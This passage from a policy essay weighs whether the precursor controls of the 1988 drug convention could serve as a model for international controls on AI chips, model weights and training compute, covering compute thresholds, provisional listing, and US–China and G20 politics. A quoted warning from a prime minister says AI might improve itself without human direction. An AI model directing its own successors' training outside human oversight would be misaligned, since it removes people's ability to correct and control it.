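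Control of 4-piperidone and its derivative took effect about five years after the first incidents. The procedure took up only the last 17 months, so faster voting would not remove most of the delay. At 2.5-fold growth a year, five years brings an almost hundredfold increase. An AI board would therefore have to start assessments itself, from its own tests, instead of waiting for a government to complain.

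Drug officials know that their system is slow. According to the notes in CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024), a lawyer told a meeting of governments that international scheduling was "reactive rather than proactive". The lawyer suggested exploring the provisional control that the two older treaties allow, and cited American emergency orders, which are temporary because US courts require due process. Article 12 does not provide for provisional control.

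For AI, a standing committee of governments that could meet within days should have the power to list an input provisionally, on the board's recommendation. The American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off two models for everybody, shows why this power needs limits. A provisional listing should restrict transfers of chips or weights without affecting existing customers. The committee should publish its criteria, and the listing should lapse after 180 days unless a full vote confirms it.

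Family listing would help more with model weights, because developers release new versions every few months. INCB (2023) covered the nine P-2-P chemicals in a single assessment. The European Commission has proposed families made up of a base molecule and a few precise modifications. It rejected a broader option, partly because some member states doubted they could enforce it.

The equivalent for weights is a listed model plus any version made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it with another. A distilled model should not count as a version, because it contains none of the original's weights and its link to the original would be very hard to prove. The board should test it like any other model. Even this narrow definition would cover some harmless versions, such as one compressed so much that it lost the dangerous ability. Their owners would need a quick way to have them tested and released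 from control.

Speed also makes it more important to remove old entries. Each entry could expire after three years unless two thirds of the commission's members voted to renew it. That would clear out obsolete chips and models, but it would also let just over a third of the members end a useful control by not attending.

### No treaty defines a forbidden AI system

A laboratory can identify a white powder as fentanyl, which is controlled by treaty. An AI model could not be classified this way, because no treaty specifies which models are forbidden. Both findings in Article 12(4) depend on knowing that, as does every duty to look out for suspicious orders.

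The most developed proposals would forbid training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues call theirs a "Compute Pause Button". Chips would contain tamper-proof limits on how much they could compute or how many could work together. A worldwide registry would track the chips, and governments would license buyers and cap production. The group takes most of these mechanisms from work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer limiting computing power to limiting tested abilities because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

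The group mentions two limits common in regulatory proposals, 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster at the second limit has roughly 100,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. A developer with 760 H100s could do the same in a little over a year while staying far below the cluster limit. A treaty would therefore need to cover both the run and the cluster. If it covered only clusters, developers would train for longer on fewer chips.

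Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check that each country regulates its largest training runs. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied could import the best chips. He notes that each sensitive nuclear good on one international control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. He expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, and accepts that the case for them would be much weaker if developers could train leading models with far less computing power or on scattered machines.

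These are designs for institutions, not treaty texts. They also define the offence by the amount of the input, which the drug treaties never do. This is like defining heroin as anything made with more than a certain quantity of acetic anhydride. A compute limit of this kind is workable, and Belfield supports it with the good argument that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training or even releasing it. But the limit would ban a harmless model just over it and allow a dangerous one just under it.

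AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, makes three objections to plans like this. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no input that a few countries can deny to everyone else, since smugglers move chips and Chinese manufacturers may catch up. AI also becomes useful by degrees, unlike a nuclear weapon, which a country either has or does not have.

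The first two objections are weaker against a system based on precursors, since they also apply to acetic anhydride and Article 12 is meant only to make diversion harder and easier to notice. The third is more serious for Article 12 than for the nuclear treaties, because a precursor list needs a forbidden end product. If ability increases smoothly, any line between lawful and forbidden models will be partly arbitrary. Governments accept arbitrary lines elsewhere, such as speed limits, but an AI developer might gain a market by slightly exceeding the limit, whereas a driver gains little.

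The commentary recommends working through existing institutions, so an AI list could start modestly by relying on the ban on biological weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Convention already handles dual-use goods by treating a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Relying on these prohibitions would not require a new definition of a dangerous model.

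Unfortunately, they would support the entries for biological data and closed weights, which people can copy, but barely support the entry for accelerators, since designing a weapon takes few chips. Accelerators are the input governments could monitor best, but listing them would need a prohibition that nobody has agreed to.

### Washington, Beijing and the Manchester Compact

Nearly every country belongs to the 1988 Convention, and nobody opposed the American proposal to list 4-piperidone. But in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, even though the panel cannot make rules. The US representative called the panel and the associated forum for governments a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the UN. They would have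 failed under Article 12, which requires two thirds of all members, or 129 votes in the 193-member Assembly. The panel's preliminary report describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", but politics still affected its appointment.

The United States and China have argued about fentanyl for years, but both prohibit its unlicensed manufacture. They have no similar shared position on chips, because the United States controls exports partly to slow China's progress. Under a list modelled on Article 12, a Chinese company's lawful demand would count as much as an American one's. If the treaty also copied Article 24, which allows stricter national rules, the United States could sign and keep its export controls unchanged. China would then take on reporting duties without getting chips in return.

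Under Belfield's plan, the United States could offer China access to chips in exchange for inspection. That access is worth more to China now than it will be later, because Chinese manufacturers are improving. But inspection would have to apply to American data centres too, and the US government, which objected to an advisory panel, is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. Another difficulty is that Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading chips, is not a member of the UN, so it could not send notices under a UN treaty without a special arrangement that Beijing would have to tolerate.

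Britain is trying a different forum, the G20. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to his office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law.

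The G20 includes both the United States and China, and it is small enough to negotiate in. Its agreements are usually political declarations, so the compact would probably not be binding. Disclosure and independent checks could still give a future board much of its evidence. None of the four announced subjects is a forbidden kind of training or use, but the warning about self-improvement could lead to one. A rule might bar AI systems from directing the training of their successors without human approval at set stages. Large training runs of that kind would need accelerators, so the rule would give the draft list's first entry a purpose it now lacks.

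### The case for the borrowing and the case against it

The best argument for using Article 12 is that its controls were designed for trade like that in accelerators, which has few sellers and mostly honest buyers. Recent drug precursors, by contrast, have so little lawful trade that an American delegate at the 2024 meeting asked whether scheduling had become mainly a signal to criminals, since import and export controls are meant for legitimate companies. An Article 12 system would keep the accelerator trade lawful, whereas the nuclear proposals start by denying access. It would also require someone to assess the harm to lawful users before a vote.

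The best argument against the proposal is that governments would be adopting only the easier half of a drug treaty, the controls on inputs. Article 12 came after decades of agreement about which drugs to control, and it still has not stopped traffickers from getting the chemicals they need. Without a similar agreement on AI, officials would have to call an order suspicious without being able to say what they suspected. They would be tempted to judge orders by their own country's interests. A country with a strong chip industry could then use the list to obtain details of its rivals' purchases and justify doing so on safety grounds.

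The objection is decisive against binding tables today, but it has less force against a non-binding list. INCB already maintains a monitoring list of drug-making equipment, limited to items that matter internationally and that substantial evidence links to illicit manufacture. Governments willing to cooperate could start with voluntary notices for large shipments of accelerators and a small board that publishes what it learns about lawful demand and missing chips. If importing governments ignored the notices, as some do with acetic anhydride, it would be better to find out before negotiating a treaty.
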